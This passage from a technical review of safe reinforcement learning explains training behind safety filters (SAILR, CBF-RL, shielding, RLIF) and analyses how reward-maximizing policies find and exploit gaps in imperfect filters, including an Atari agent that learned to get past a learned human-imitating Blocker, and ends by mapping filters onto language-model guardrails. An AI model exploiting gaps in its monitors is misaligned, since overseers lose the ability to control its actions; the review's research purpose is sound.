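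SAILR assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so we can add 1 to every reward for the cart in case B. If the cart stays near the edge and γ is 0.9, always proposing 0.4 earns 0.91 / (1 − 0.9) = 9.1. Always proposing 0.9 earns −1 in SAILR's surrogate problem, but would still earn (0.91 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.9) = 6.6 with the squared correction penalty from earlier and a weight of 1.

The shift matters because, with the original negative rewards, an agent could benefit from ending the episode. If the best safe command earned −0.36 per step, continuing would give a total reward of −3.6, so the agent would do better to trigger the filter and lose only 1.

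SAILR avoids the problem with Gadipudi and colleagues' SAC policy because it never credits an unsafe proposal with the good outcome of the filter's correction. But its −1, like any fixed penalty, is the same for proposals of 0.41 and 0.9, so the agent can't learn from it which is closer to being safe.

### SAILR's guarantee

Wagener and colleagues prove two bounds for the policy after the filter is gone. Suppose its return in the surrogate problem is within ε of the best possible. Then

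return lost ≤ 2P / (1 − γ) + ε

probability of failure ≤ Q̄(start) + (σ + η) / (1 − γ) + ε

P is the probability that the best safe policy would trigger the filter, Q̄(start) is the estimated risk of the backup policy from the starting state, and σ is the most by which the risk estimate can be too optimistic at any step. Both probabilities give less weight to later events, as the discounted return does.

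The safety bound follows from three facts:

1. With the filter on, each step adds at most σ + η to the backup policy's risk. Over a discounted episode this comes to at most (σ + η) / (1 − γ).
2. The policy behaves the same with and without the filter until the first override. Removing the filter can therefore raise the probability of failure by no more than the probability of an override.
3. An override costs the agent at least 1 compared with choosing an allowed action. A policy that triggered the filter with a probability above ε would therefore fall more than ε short of the best return.

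The third step requires the filter to leave at least one allowed action in every state. Wagener and colleagues call such a filter *partial*. If a state has no allowed action, even the best policy in the surrogate problem may enter that state, because the reward it collects on the way can outweigh the penalty.

The assumptions about the filter are otherwise mild. The backup policy only has to be safe from the starting state, and the risk estimate can contain errors. Planning k steps further ahead multiplies σ by γᵏ, so a filter with a longer lookahead has a smaller error term.

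In practice the bounds are hard to use as a safety certificate. With γ = 0.99, returns can be as high as 100, and keeping the ε term below 5 percent requires a policy within 0.05 of the best return. A tolerance of η = 0.01 already adds 0.01 / 0.01 = 1 to the failure bound, which makes it meaningless. A larger penalty would help with the first problem. Changing it from −1 to −10 divides the ε term in the safety bound by 10, while the multiplier on P in the return bound rises only from 101 to 110. (The 2 / (1 − γ) above is a rounded-up version of that multiplier.)

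### A filter that was safe only during training

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR with PPO on two simulated robots. A point robot earned reward for moving fast around a circle that extended beyond its permitted area, as in case B. A half-cheetah, the running robot from earlier, earned reward for speed but had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. The researchers compared SAILR with CPO and two related methods, with ten training runs per method on the first task and eight on the second.

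On the point robot, SAILR's policies earned more reward than the others and were safer during training and when deployed without the filter. On the half-cheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training and earned about as much reward as CPO.

In the half-cheetah experiments, one version of SAILR used a simple filter that predicted the height of the body part after the proposed action. This filter prevented every violation during training, but the resulting policies were consistently unsafe once it was removed. Versions whose filter planned several steps ahead produced policies that were consistently safe.

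Wagener and colleagues think the simple filter probably wasn't partial. For example, if the body part is already moving quickly towards the limit, a filter that looks one step ahead may reject every action. The agent then receives the penalty whatever it does, so it learns nothing about which action to take in that state. A filter can therefore prevent violations during training without helping the agent learn to act safely.

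### Adding the barrier to the reward

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, train a policy with a control barrier filter and an extra reward term based on the same barrier. They aim for a humanoid robot that needs no filter at runtime, partly because a real robot's noisy estimates of its own state make one hard to use.

As in Gadipudi and colleagues' filter, the limit on the robot's approach speed is αh, where h is now the distance to the nearest obstacle. If the policy proposes a faster approach, the filter removes the excess speed x. In Yang and colleagues' navigation task, the policy also receives

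barrier reward = 100 · (−x + exp(−x² / 0.5²) − 1)

Suppose a robot is 0.2 metres from an obstacle, α is 2 per second, and the policy proposes driving straight at the obstacle at 1 metre per second. The limit is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 metres per second, so x = 0.6 and the barrier reward is 100 × (−0.6 + 0.24 − 1), or about −136. Moving towards the goal at full speed earns only 20 per step, so the reward strongly favours a policy that slows down by itself.

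The exponential term never falls below −1, so it can't overwhelm the rest of the reward, but it flattens out when the violation is large. The −x term is unbounded and has a constant slope, so the policy can still learn which way to move when its proposal is very unsafe. Unlike the slope of the squared correction penalty, this slope doesn't shrink to zero as the proposal approaches the boundary.

The method assumes that the designer already has a valid barrier and can calculate how it changes with the robot's position. It needs only a simplified model, such as the position of the robot's body or foot, instead of the full dynamics of every joint. Yang and colleagues prove that a filter designed for continuous motion still works in a simulator that moves in small time steps:

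h after k steps ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ · h at the start − error

The error disappears as the time step Δt approaches zero. This result covers the robot with its filter, but the evidence for the policy without the filter is experimental.

### What the barrier reward contributed

Yang and colleagues trained four policies to steer a simulated robot to a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, then tested them in 1,000 random environments. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal.

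| Training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

Policies trained with only the filter performed worse when run without it than policies trained with neither the filter nor the barrier reward. This is clear evidence that the filter-trained policies depended on the filter, because all the policies did the same task and nearly all the drop in performance appeared when the filter was removed.

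The barrier reward accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the filter during training raised the success rate in tests without the filter by only 0.8 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance in 1,000 tests. The benefit was larger when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's velocity (91.7 percent with both the reward and the filter, 87.6 percent with the reward alone). The filter helped more clearly during training, where it prevented violations and sped up learning.

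Yang and colleagues say the combined policy internalized safety. It had learned a lot about avoiding obstacles, but it still failed about seven times as often without the filter as with it.

They then trained policies in simulation for a Unitree G1 humanoid and ran them on the real robot without a filter. In one task, an operator's speed commands would have driven the robot into obstacles. The robot located the obstacles with a camera and changed its speed to avoid them. In the other task, climbing stairs, the barrier was the distance between the swinging foot and the next stair. The robot could not see the stairs and relied on measurements from its own body. It climbed stairs 30 cm high, while a robot trained without the changes caught its feet and stumbled.

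These demonstrations show that the method can work on complicated hardware, but they don't include failure rates. The stair-climbing reward also included a modified foot-lifting term and a penalty for foot force, which may explain part of the improvement. Gadipudi and colleagues' adaptation of the method to teams, described in the previous section, was much less successful.

### Learning from a planner's corrections

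A penalty indicates that the policy's proposed action was wrong, but not which action to take instead. The filter's correction can supply that information if it is a good action for the task. Many backup policies don't provide good task actions, because their only purpose is to reach safety.

Bastani (2019) introduced *model predictive shielding* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*. The method switches between a learned policy and a backup policy while the robot is running. Like Oh and colleagues' rollout-based filter, it allows an action only if the backup policy could still bring the robot to a safe stop afterwards. Otherwise the backup policy takes over and typically brakes, even when steering around the obstacle would also be safe.

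Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace this default correction with a planner. It searches for the sequence of n actions that maximizes

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ · Q(sₙ, aₙ)

and keeps the robot in states from which the backup policy could still stop it. Q is the learning agent's own critic, so the planner can take into account rewards beyond the end of its plan. The robot executes the first action and then repeats the check. If the planner finds nothing, the backup policy acts.

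The algorithm stores two tuples after an override. One pairs the proposed action with a large penalty and no next state, much as SAILR does. The other contains the planner's action and its actual result. For the cart in case A, an ideal planner would replace a proposed 0.9 with 0.2, the best command for the task, while a projection would give 0.4 and an emergency stop would give 0. The planner's correction therefore provides information about the task as well as about safety.

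In Banerjee and colleagues' method, the policy learns from the planner through the critic. The critic learns to rate the planner's actions highly when they lead to good outcomes, and TD3 then moves the policy towards actions the critic rates highly. The paper says the policy learns to "imitate" the planner, though the training algorithm has no separate imitation objective. A better critic also improves the planner, but early in training a poor critic can lead the planner into dead ends.

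The paper defines *recovery regret* as the expected return lost because the correction is not the best possible action. With unlimited search, the bound on this loss shrinks in proportion to γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor and n is the number of steps planned. If γ is 0.9, planning five more steps reduces the bound by 41 percent. With n = 5, the unoptimized program took 0.4 seconds for each override. It also required an exact, deterministic model of the environment.

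In the hardest of the 13 tasks, the agent has to pass through gaps in two thick, rotating walls around the goal. Ordinary model predictive shielding pushed the agent back whenever it tried to enter the first gap, and most agents never got through. When the agent was controlled by acceleration commands, the ordinary shield intervened 240 times per episode and the return was −0.9, compared with 24 interventions and a return of 13.0 with the planner.

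Across the eight tasks with moving obstacles, the figures in the paper's results table average 21 interventions per episode with the planner and 90 without it. (The paper's text gives 24.7 and 124.1, which don't match the table.) The policies clearly learned to rely less on the shield, though on one task it still intervened 105 times per episode. These counts were taken with the shield on, so they don't show how many of the overridden actions would have caused a crash.

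### Using the intervention itself as the reward

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) ignores the task reward. When an expert takes over from the policy, the action just before the takeover earns −1, and every other action earns 0. The expert can control the robot for a few steps, and an off-policy algorithm learns from both the expert's steps and the policy's own.

People can often recognize a mistake more easily than they can correct it. For example, a safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision. A policy trained to imitate the driver would learn to brake at the last moment, but one trained to avoid interventions can learn to slow down earlier.

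This only works if the timing of interventions contains information about the task. Otherwise the policy can avoid interventions without doing the task, as the lander described earlier did by staying away from the ground. Luo and colleagues avoid this problem with a simulated expert that usually intervenes when its own action would be better for the task than the policy's by more than a margin δ. Unlike a safety filter, this expert also intervenes on actions that are safe but useless for the task.

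The experiments used very weak experts, which scored 10 to 20 percent as high as a good policy. The table gives the learned policies' scores on a scale where the good policy scores 100. The third column shows the best of the methods that imitate the expert's corrections, and the last column shows imitation without interventions.

| Task | RLIF | RLIF, random interventions | Imitating corrections | Imitation, no interventions |
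|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand rotating a pen | 64 | 28 | 29 | 54 |
| Two-legged walker | 103 | 19 | 20 | 44 |
| Hopping robot | 108 | 75 | 25 | 65 |

Imitating a weak expert's corrections gave worse results than having no corrections, while RLIF benefited from the same expert's judgement of when to intervene. RLIF's advantage on the pen task is uncertain because results for both RLIF and imitation without interventions varied widely there. Random interventions were much less useful, as one would expect if RLIF learns from when the expert chooses to intervene.

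A person also supervised a real robot arm as it learned from camera images to insert a peg and unfold a cloth. Its success rate reached 100 percent on the peg task after six rounds of training and 95 percent on the cloth task after seven. These results measure how well the arm performed the tasks, but they offer little evidence about whether a policy trained this way would avoid rare, dangerous failures once nobody could intervene.

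### Withdrawing the supervisor gradually

Carr and colleagues' shield, discussed in the previous section, acted on a shrinking share of steps. Zhang, Balkcom and Li (2019), in *Towards Physically Safe Reinforcement Learning under Supervision*, instead blend the supervisor's command with the learner's at every step:

executed action = k · supervisor's action + (1 − k) · learner's action

One training signal, with weight k, moves the learner towards the supervisor's action, and another, with weight 1 − k, moves it towards actions that the critic rates highly. The weight k starts near 1 and falls towards 0 during training, so the learner mostly copies the supervisor at first and mostly pursues the task reward later.

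This arrangement assumes that the supervisor can already do the task reasonably well, which many safety filters can't. The blend also lacks a filter's safety guarantee. If the supervisor commands 0.2 and the learner 0.9, the cart moves at 0.27 when k is 0.9. When k is 0.7, it moves at 0.41 and goes over the edge, even though the supervisor's command still has most of the weight.

Zhang and colleagues train a second network, the *pioneer*, for the next value of k, so that the blended action stays about the same when the supervisor's share falls. In the example above, the blended command is 0.34 at k = 0.8. If k then drops to 0.75, the pioneer has to output 0.76 instead of 0.9 to keep the command at 0.34. Repeating this until k reaches 0 would leave a learner that outputs 0.34 by itself.

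A test of the method on a simulated lunar lander reduced k by 6 percent every four episodes. After 300 episodes, the supervisor contributed less than 1 percent. Without the pioneer, performance dropped sharply when k fell below 0.47. With the pioneer and a good supervisor, most landings remained successful.

A weak supervisor crashed 54 times in 300 episodes when it acted alone, and the blended controller crashed 23 times. But learning from a weak supervisor brought little improvement on pendulum-balancing and robot-arm reaching tasks. Zhang and colleagues measured the blended controller but did not test the learner alone. Testing the blended controller when the supervisor's share is below 1 percent comes close to testing the learner alone, but the crash counts cover the whole period in which the supervisor was being withdrawn, when it was often still contributing a lot.

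### The policy also learns the filter's mistakes

All these methods teach the policy which actions a particular filter or supervisor classifies as bad. If that classification is wrong, the policy can keep the error after the filter is removed.

Suppose SAILR trains the cart in case A with the over-cautious cap of 0.1 from earlier. The best command, 0.2, then ends the episode, so the policy learns to stay at or below 0.1. Removing the cap makes 0.2 available again, but the policy has already learned to avoid it.

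SAILR's first bound on this loss depends on P, the probability that the best safe policy would trigger the filter. With γ = 0.99 and P = 0.05, the policy could lose up to 10 of a possible 100 units of return, even if training otherwise worked perfectly. Wagener and colleagues note that any method based on interventions has this limitation.

The source of the error differs between methods. Banerjee and colleagues' planner avoids every state from which its backup policy can't stop, even if a more skilful controller could recover. In CBF-RL, the robot learns to approach obstacles more slowly than necessary if α is small. RLIF depends on the expert's judgement, and Luo and colleagues found that their policies got worse as the value estimate used to decide when to intervene became less accurate.

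A filter can also be too permissive. If the cart's cap were 0.5, proposed commands between 0.4 and 0.5 would bring no override penalty, and a policy that maximizes reward might learn to use them. The policy could still learn to avoid these commands if falls reduced its reward, but the filter would no longer be keeping training safe.

Wagener and colleagues suggest updating the risk estimate with data from training, which could make an over-cautious filter less restrictive. They prove that, among the safest filters of their type, one based on the lowest achievable risk lets the agent explore the most. That ideal is hard to approach because a strict filter gives the agent no data on the actions it blocks.

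## Does a reward-maximizing policy find the gaps in an imperfect filter?

If the filter caps the cart's commands at 0.5 when the safe limit is 0.4, every command between the two is a *gap*, an unsafe action that the filter lets through. Engineers usually describe an imperfect filter by its error rate on a set of test cases. Even an accurate error rate can be a poor guide to how often the system will act unsafely, because training changes which actions the policy proposes.

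### One gap in a thousand actions

Suppose an agent chooses among 900 safe actions, which earn a reward of 1, and 100 unsafe actions, which earn 2. The filter detects 99 of the unsafe actions and replaces each with a safe one, so proposing any of them earns 1. It misses the remaining one, which still earns 2.

Someone who tested this filter once on every action would find that it catches 99 percent of the unsafe ones and makes the right decision 99.9 percent of the time. A policy that picks at random executes the missed action once in 1,000 tries. But the missed action is the only one that earns more than 1, so a policy that fully maximizes reward picks it every time, and everything it does is unsafe. The filter is the same in both cases. In general,

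share of unsafe executed actions = sum of π(a) over all the gaps

Training determines how much probability π the policy assigns to the gaps the filter leaves. Closing some of the gaps makes the rest harder to find, but a fully trained policy is equally unsafe whether one gap remains or fifty.

A correction penalty doesn't help here because it only lowers the reward for the 99 actions the filter blocks. The filter never corrects the one it misses, so that action still earns 2.

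Training can also look safe for a long time. Suppose the policy keeps one score per action, starts out uniform and follows the exact policy gradient. Each update then raises the missed action's score in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is that action's probability, so the updates are tiny at first and grow as p rises toward 0.5. Halfway through the training needed to reach p = 0.5, the policy still picks the missed action only about once in 500 tries. The rise from 10 to 50 percent takes only about the last 1 percent of that training.

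### What the pull depends on

Training favours a gap only if the action the filter misses brings more reward than safe behaviour. If the missed action had a reward of 1 like all the others, no update would favour it, and if its reward were 0.5, training would drive its probability towards zero. The same is true of the cart with its cap at 0.5. In case A the best command is still 0.2, so training moves the policy away from the gap. In case B the reward keeps rising as the command increases to 0.5, so the policy learns to send the cart over the edge. A penalty for the unsafe outcome could also remove the incentive, provided that the reward function detects outcomes that the filter missed.

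The policy also has to find the gap by exploring. A uniform policy has a 63 percent chance of trying the missed action at least once in 1,000 tries, and a 99 percent chance in 5,000. If the gap opened only after one particular sequence of three actions, the chance per attempt would be one in a billion, and the policy would probably never find it. The agent can't learn from its other experience that unsafe actions give a reward of 2, because the filter replaces the 99 similar ones with actions that give a reward of 1.

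The filter also has to stay fixed. If someone closes the gap, the missed action earns 1 like the rest and loses its advantage. A policy that had settled on that action would then trigger the filter at every step but do no harm. The perfect filter in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* has no gap to find.

### Steering towards states where the filter is weak

When actions have lasting effects, the agent can also learn to go where the gaps are. Suppose a robot's filter catches every unsafe action in a bright room but misses one in a dark room k steps away. The robot earns 1 per step in the bright room, nothing while it moves between rooms, and 2 per step for the missed action in the dark one. Then

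value of staying = 1 / (1 − γ)

value of moving = γᵏ · 2 / (1 − γ)

Moving is worth more whenever γᵏ is above ½. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot should move if the dark room is at most 6 steps away, and with 0.99, at most 68. An untrained robot might rarely go that far, so tests on the states it visits could miss the problem.

This resembles the incentive Langlois and Everitt describe, to steer towards states where overrides restrict the agent less, but it also affects algorithms that ignore overrides. Q-learning with executed actions learns nothing about the actions that the filter blocks in the bright room. The filter doesn't intervene in the dark room, so Q-learning correctly learns that the missed action gives a reward of 2 and that moving to the dark room is worthwhile.

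### Three Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained agents on three Atari games behind a filter that imitated a human overseer, and in one game the agent learned to get past the filter. For about 4.5 hours per game, one of two researchers from the team watched every frame of the slowed-down game and blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. A safe action replaced each blocked one, and the agent received a penalty.

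A small image-recognition network, the *Blocker*, then learned from these decisions which actions to block in which situations. Saunders and colleagues set its threshold to block too much rather than too little. They chose only catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment, so the Blocker never had to predict far ahead. The Blocker took over for 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed.

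| Game | Catastrophe | Without oversight | With the final Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 catastrophes | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 catastrophes | None |
| Road Runner | Dying on Level 1 | More than 10,000 catastrophes (0.005 per frame) | 0.0001 per frame |

An agent trained with A3C, a close relative of A2C, mastered Pong without a single catastrophe. The same Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when Saunders and colleagues used it with other agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. That agent was a good test of whether the Blocker could withstand frequent attempts, but it apparently no longer gained anything from entering the zone, so it had little incentive to search for a gap.

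Even after mastering Pong, the original agent still tried to enter the zone in about 1 of every 100 episodes. The attempts became rarer only when Saunders and colleagues switched off learning. They attribute the continued attempts to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network gradually loses what it learned about events it no longer experiences. A policy can therefore keep attempting actions that the filter blocks, even when it would gain nothing from a gap.

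In Space Invaders, it was hard to collect examples of the agent shooting each of the three barriers. Once the overseer had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier and rarely went near the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that an overseer would need 70 hours to see enough shots at all three. They solved this by starting the agent in the middle or on the right in some episodes. Otherwise, the Blocker would have had few examples of shots at the other barriers, and the agent might later have discovered that it could shoot them without being blocked.

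The game Road Runner met all the conditions for a policy to exploit a gap in the filter. The player controls a bird chased by a coyote and loses a life by touching the coyote. But an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of Level 1, where it earns more points than on the harder Level 2. Researchers already knew that agents learn to do this.

The first Blocker kept deaths rare early in training, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The agent had found a new version of the trick, in which it ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues think the Blocker failed because this position looks different from the rest of the game. In preliminary experiments, the agent had beaten an earlier Blocker in other ways.

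They then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. At that rate, 16 million frames would still contain about 1,600 deaths.

This is good evidence that an agent can find a gap in a learned filter when exploiting it increases reward, even without being designed to look for one. It doesn't show how often this happens with better filters. The Blocker was a small network with little training data, and label errors must have caused much of its weakness, since correcting a few of them helped so much. The success in the other two games is also limited evidence that a simple filter withstands optimization, because neither agent could gain much reward by causing a catastrophe.

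### More recent measurements

Few recent studies seem to measure this directly. A clean test would train a policy behind a flawed filter and compare it with an untrained policy behind the same filter. Zhang and colleagues come close to this with a point mass on a line. The mass has to stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward is highest 2 units away, so a policy can earn more reward by exploiting any gap in the filter. The table compares the best possible safe controller with PPO policies trained through different filters.

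| Controller | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Best safe controller | −219.4 | 100% |
| Barrier filter, cautious setting | −241.4 | 99.95% |
| Barrier filter, loose setting | −187.5 | 0% |
| Learned filter, full safety weight | −220.6 | 100% |
| Learned filter, half the safety weight | −220.5 | 99.99% |
| Learned filter, a quarter of the safety weight | −208.2 | 0.01% |
| New policy behind the finished learned filter | −221.1 | 99.98% |

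The barrier filter is flawed because it treats the mass as if it could change speed instantly. Its loose setting allows an approach speed of up to 3 times the remaining distance, so at a distance of 1 the mass may travel at a speed of 3. Because its acceleration is limited, the mass can stop within that distance only if its speed is about 1.4 or less. The cautious setting allows a speed of only 0.5 at that distance, which leaves plenty of room to brake.

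With the loose setting, every episode was unsafe, and the policy earned more reward than any safe controller could. The learned filter had a similar threshold. Halving the maximum weight that its training gave to safety had little effect, but cutting it to a quarter made almost every episode unsafe, and the return again exceeded the best safe return. On the car task, where reward conflicts less directly with safety, 95 percent of episodes were still safe after the same reduction.

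These results fit the selection argument, but Zhang and colleagues don't interpret them this way, and ran the tests to compare designs. They did not test an untrained policy with the flawed filters, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from training. A filter as loose as the barrier filter might have let many other policies leave the safe zone too.

The last row of the table suggests the opposite. A policy trained from scratch behind a finished, unchanging filter stayed safe in nearly every episode, even though its reward encouraged it to leave the safe zone. So an approximate filter can withstand optimization, at least on a system with two state variables and one command. However, Zhang and colleagues reported the safest of three late checkpoints, so the policy may have been safe for only part of that time.

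### Filter errors on policies that never trained against the filter

A filter can be weaker than its test score suggests even when no policy has trained against it. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) studies robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into arm movements. These policies often complete a task while breaking a safety rule, for example by knocking over another object. Bolla's filter draws up to 16 candidate movements from the policy, predicts the result of each, and executes one that should be safe.

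When the filter made its predictions with an exact copy of the simulator, it raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on two families of benchmark tasks. Bolla then tested whether learned critics could replace the simulator. Such critics are usually scored by the probability that they rate a random unsafe case as riskier than a random safe one, where guessing gives 0.5. With all situations pooled, the critics scored between 0.78 and 0.86.

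But a critic that never saw the proposed movement also scored 0.86. The pooled score therefore measured how well the critics recognized dangerous situations. When they ranked candidates within a single situation, they scored only 0.55 to 0.56. When the policy's first choice was unsafe and at least one candidate was safe, the best critic picked a safe one 56 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent by chance.

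Averages were also misleading for the robot's measurements. When Bolla gave the exact simulator slightly wrong object positions, errors from a camera-based estimator, with a median of 0.56 mm, removed more of the safety gain than random errors with about the same median, at least partly because the largest camera errors were much bigger.

These errors came from the filter alone, because no policy in the study was trained to exploit them. A policy trained behind such a critic could probably exploit its errors easily, since reinforcement learning improves a policy by comparing actions in the same state, and the critics barely beat guessing at that comparison. Better data might help, because only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions included both safe and unsafe candidates. All the tests took place in simulation.

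### Retraining on discovered failures

The correction that Saunders and colleagues made to the Road Runner Blocker is an informal version of *counterexample-guided repair*, in which a designer finds failures, fixes them and searches again. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, describe a formal version that repairs the policy together with a *safety critic*, a learned estimate of how close the policy will come to failing. In their notation, c(s) is negative when state s is unsafe, and the critic estimates

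V(s) = lowest value of c over the states that follow from s

For the cart, c could be 0.4 minus its position. If a run takes the cart as far as 0.5, then V is −0.1. The algorithm

1. searches for *counterexamples*, which are starting states from which the policy reaches an unsafe state;
2. adjusts the critic until it gives all of them a negative value;
3. adjusts the policy to maximize its return while the critic's value for those states is at least zero;
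4. repeats the second and third steps until the known counterexamples are gone, then searches for new ones.

The critic needs repair too, because the third step only requires the policy to satisfy the critic. If the critic is wrong about the changed policy, that policy may still be unsafe. Boetius and Leue point out that the procedure can even cycle. After the first repair, the critic learns from the new policy and may forget what was wrong with the old one. The policy can then return to its original parameters, which the critic now accepts. Keeping the old unsafe runs in the critic's training data prevents this.

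The repaired policy is safe from every starting state if the algorithm stops and its search is guaranteed to find a counterexample whenever one exists. But the algorithm is not guaranteed to stop, and such an exhaustive search is hard for large systems. Boetius and Leue present the algorithm without experiments, so it is still unclear how well it works in practice.

Repair after the fact also means that each gap causes at least one failure before anyone closes it. This is acceptable in a simulator, but not if the failure injures someone. Finding failures also becomes more expensive as they become rarer. Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

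time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a human spent 0.8 seconds on each observation and saw one attempted catastrophe per 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples took a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would take about 110 days. The paper suggests using agents that seek out catastrophes early, which would find more gaps per hour of human work.

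### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

A filter can also block actions that lead to situations poorly covered by its training data. This addresses gaps like the corner in Road Runner, where the image was unlike most of that data.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how such gaps arise in filters that rely on a *world model*, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show next. They simulated a car with two obstacles to avoid and trained a world model on data with no examples of the car entering one of them. The model predicted that a car entering that obstacle would jump to a safe place, so a filter built on the model would have let the car drive into it.

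Their remedy is to train several networks to make the same prediction and measure how much their predictions disagree. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the situation as a failure. They set the threshold using familiar data so that the filter rarely rejects similar situations.

Seo and colleagues tested the new filter on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The arm failed in 41 percent of trials without a filter, 30 percent with an ordinary one and 20 percent with the new one. The new filter intervened more often, on 38 percent of actions instead of 7 percent, and the share of unfinished trials rose from 1 to 8 percent. Seo and colleagues warn that the model can be wrong about familiar situations, and their method wouldn't detect those errors. The arm's policy had not trained behind the filter, so these figures don't show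 how well the filter would work against a policy optimized behind it.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* provides that test. Its method, Dyna-SAuR, trains a filter entirely inside a learned model of the environment. The filter receives a reward of 1 for every step that is both safe and familiar to the model, and a penalty of 100 as soon as either condition fails, so an unfamiliar state is penalized as heavily as a crash. The task policy then trains behind this filter and collects new data. Training the model on this data expands the familiar region, so the next filter can be less strict.

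On the cart-and-pole task, the reward encouraged the policy to move the cart towards the end of its track, but Dyna-SAuR failed at most once in each of ten training runs. On that task and a simulated walking robot, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than the three methods it was compared with. This may be partly because each round starts with a new filter and a new policy, so no policy has long to find gaps in any one filter.

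The method needs a lot of data before it can protect the agent. The cart required 30,000 initial steps and the walking robot 4 million, all collected without safety constraints. The failure counts exclude these steps. The walking robot's performance also stopped improving, apparently because the familiar region grew too slowly in a task with so many variables. A filter that rejects everything unfamiliar closes gaps, but it also keeps the agent from discovering better behaviour outside its data.

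### Safety margins

A margin works well when the filter's error has a known limit. If the designer knows only that the cart's edge lies between 0.3 and 0.5, a cap of 0.3 leaves no gap. As shown earlier, this cap doesn't change the best reward in case A but lowers it in case B.

Learned filters usually have no such limit. Suppose that n unsafe actions pay more than safe behaviour and that the filter misses each of them independently with probability q. The chance that it leaves at least one gap is

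1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 100 tempting unsafe actions and a miss rate of 1 percent, the chance of at least one gap is 63 percent. A margin that cuts the miss rate to 0.1 percent lowers that chance to about 10 percent. But with 10,000 such actions, the same filter leaves ten gaps on average and almost certainly leaves at least one. To keep the risk constant, the miss rate has to fall in proportion to the number of tempting unsafe actions, which is especially hard for a monitor used in training a language model. In practice, a filter tends to make the same errors on similar actions, so it probably has fewer gaps than this formula predicts, but they are wider and easier to find.

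A fixed margin must also be large enough to cover the filter's worst errors, so it restricts the agent everywhere. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a margin that adapts while the robot is running. The filter compares the world model's predictions with what the robot then observes, uses the recent errors to estimate a range of possible states, and evaluates safety at the worst state in that range. The margin can therefore be wide where the model has been inaccurate and narrow elsewhere, but it widens only after the model has made its first errors.

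## What happens when a language model is trained with a guardrail in the loop?

A *guardrail* is a safety filter on the output of a language model. The model writes text in small pieces called *tokens*, each a word or part of one. Some of that text may be a *tool call*, which instructs another program to run a search, execute code or buy something. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, build a guardrail from the same three parts as a filter in control engineering: a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention scheme. The other parts correspond as follows:

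| Part | Cart | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position | The conversation so far, including results from tools |
| Policy | Rule that outputs a speed | The model |
| Proposed action | Speed command | A reply or tool call |
| Override | Cap at 0.4 | A refusal, an edited reply or a denied call |
| Executed action | Capped command | What reaches the user or the tool |

Taking a tool off the model's list is a form of masking, and a stock refusal is a replacement, like stopping the cart. Deleting one dangerous line from a program comes closest to projection. But the "nearest safe text" is hard to define, because adding "not" barely changes a sentence's wording but reverses its meaning.

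### Guardrails added after training

Developers add most guardrails after training. Llama Guard, for example, is a language model that classifies prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. The model being filtered is no longer learning, so blocking a reply changes what the user sees but not what the model will propose next time. Blocked replies affect learning only if the developer later trains the model on them.

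Pandya and colleagues criticize refusal because it can itself be dangerous. If a model is steering a car towards an obstacle, blocking its output may cause the crash. Their guardrail, ReGuard, replaces the risky output with a safe one. It uses a margin ℓ(s), the distance between state s and failure, which is negative once failure has occurred. For a shopping agent, ℓ is the budget minus the total in the cart. The safety value of a state is the smallest margin that will occur if the agent does its best from then on:

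V(s) = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ)

States with V of at least zero form the largest safe set, the Ω* of Oh and colleagues' theorem. Pandya and colleagues approximate this value with reinforcement learning, using the target

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s′) + γ · min(ℓ(s′), highest Q in s′)

Suppose an action would leave a car 2 metres from the nearest obstacle, but the best continuation from there has a value of −0.5. With γ = 0.9, Q is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.25. ReGuard therefore intervenes while the car still has room to turn. A monitor that checked only the next state would measure a margin of 2 metres and allow the action.

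ReGuard writes the substitute by adding its safety values, multiplied by a weight β, to an ordinary language model's scores for each possible next token. If that model scores "straight" at 3 and "left" at 2, and their safety values are −0.5 and 0.5, then with β = 2 the totals are 2 and 3. The probability of "left" rises from 27 to 73 percent.

### How well ReGuard steers

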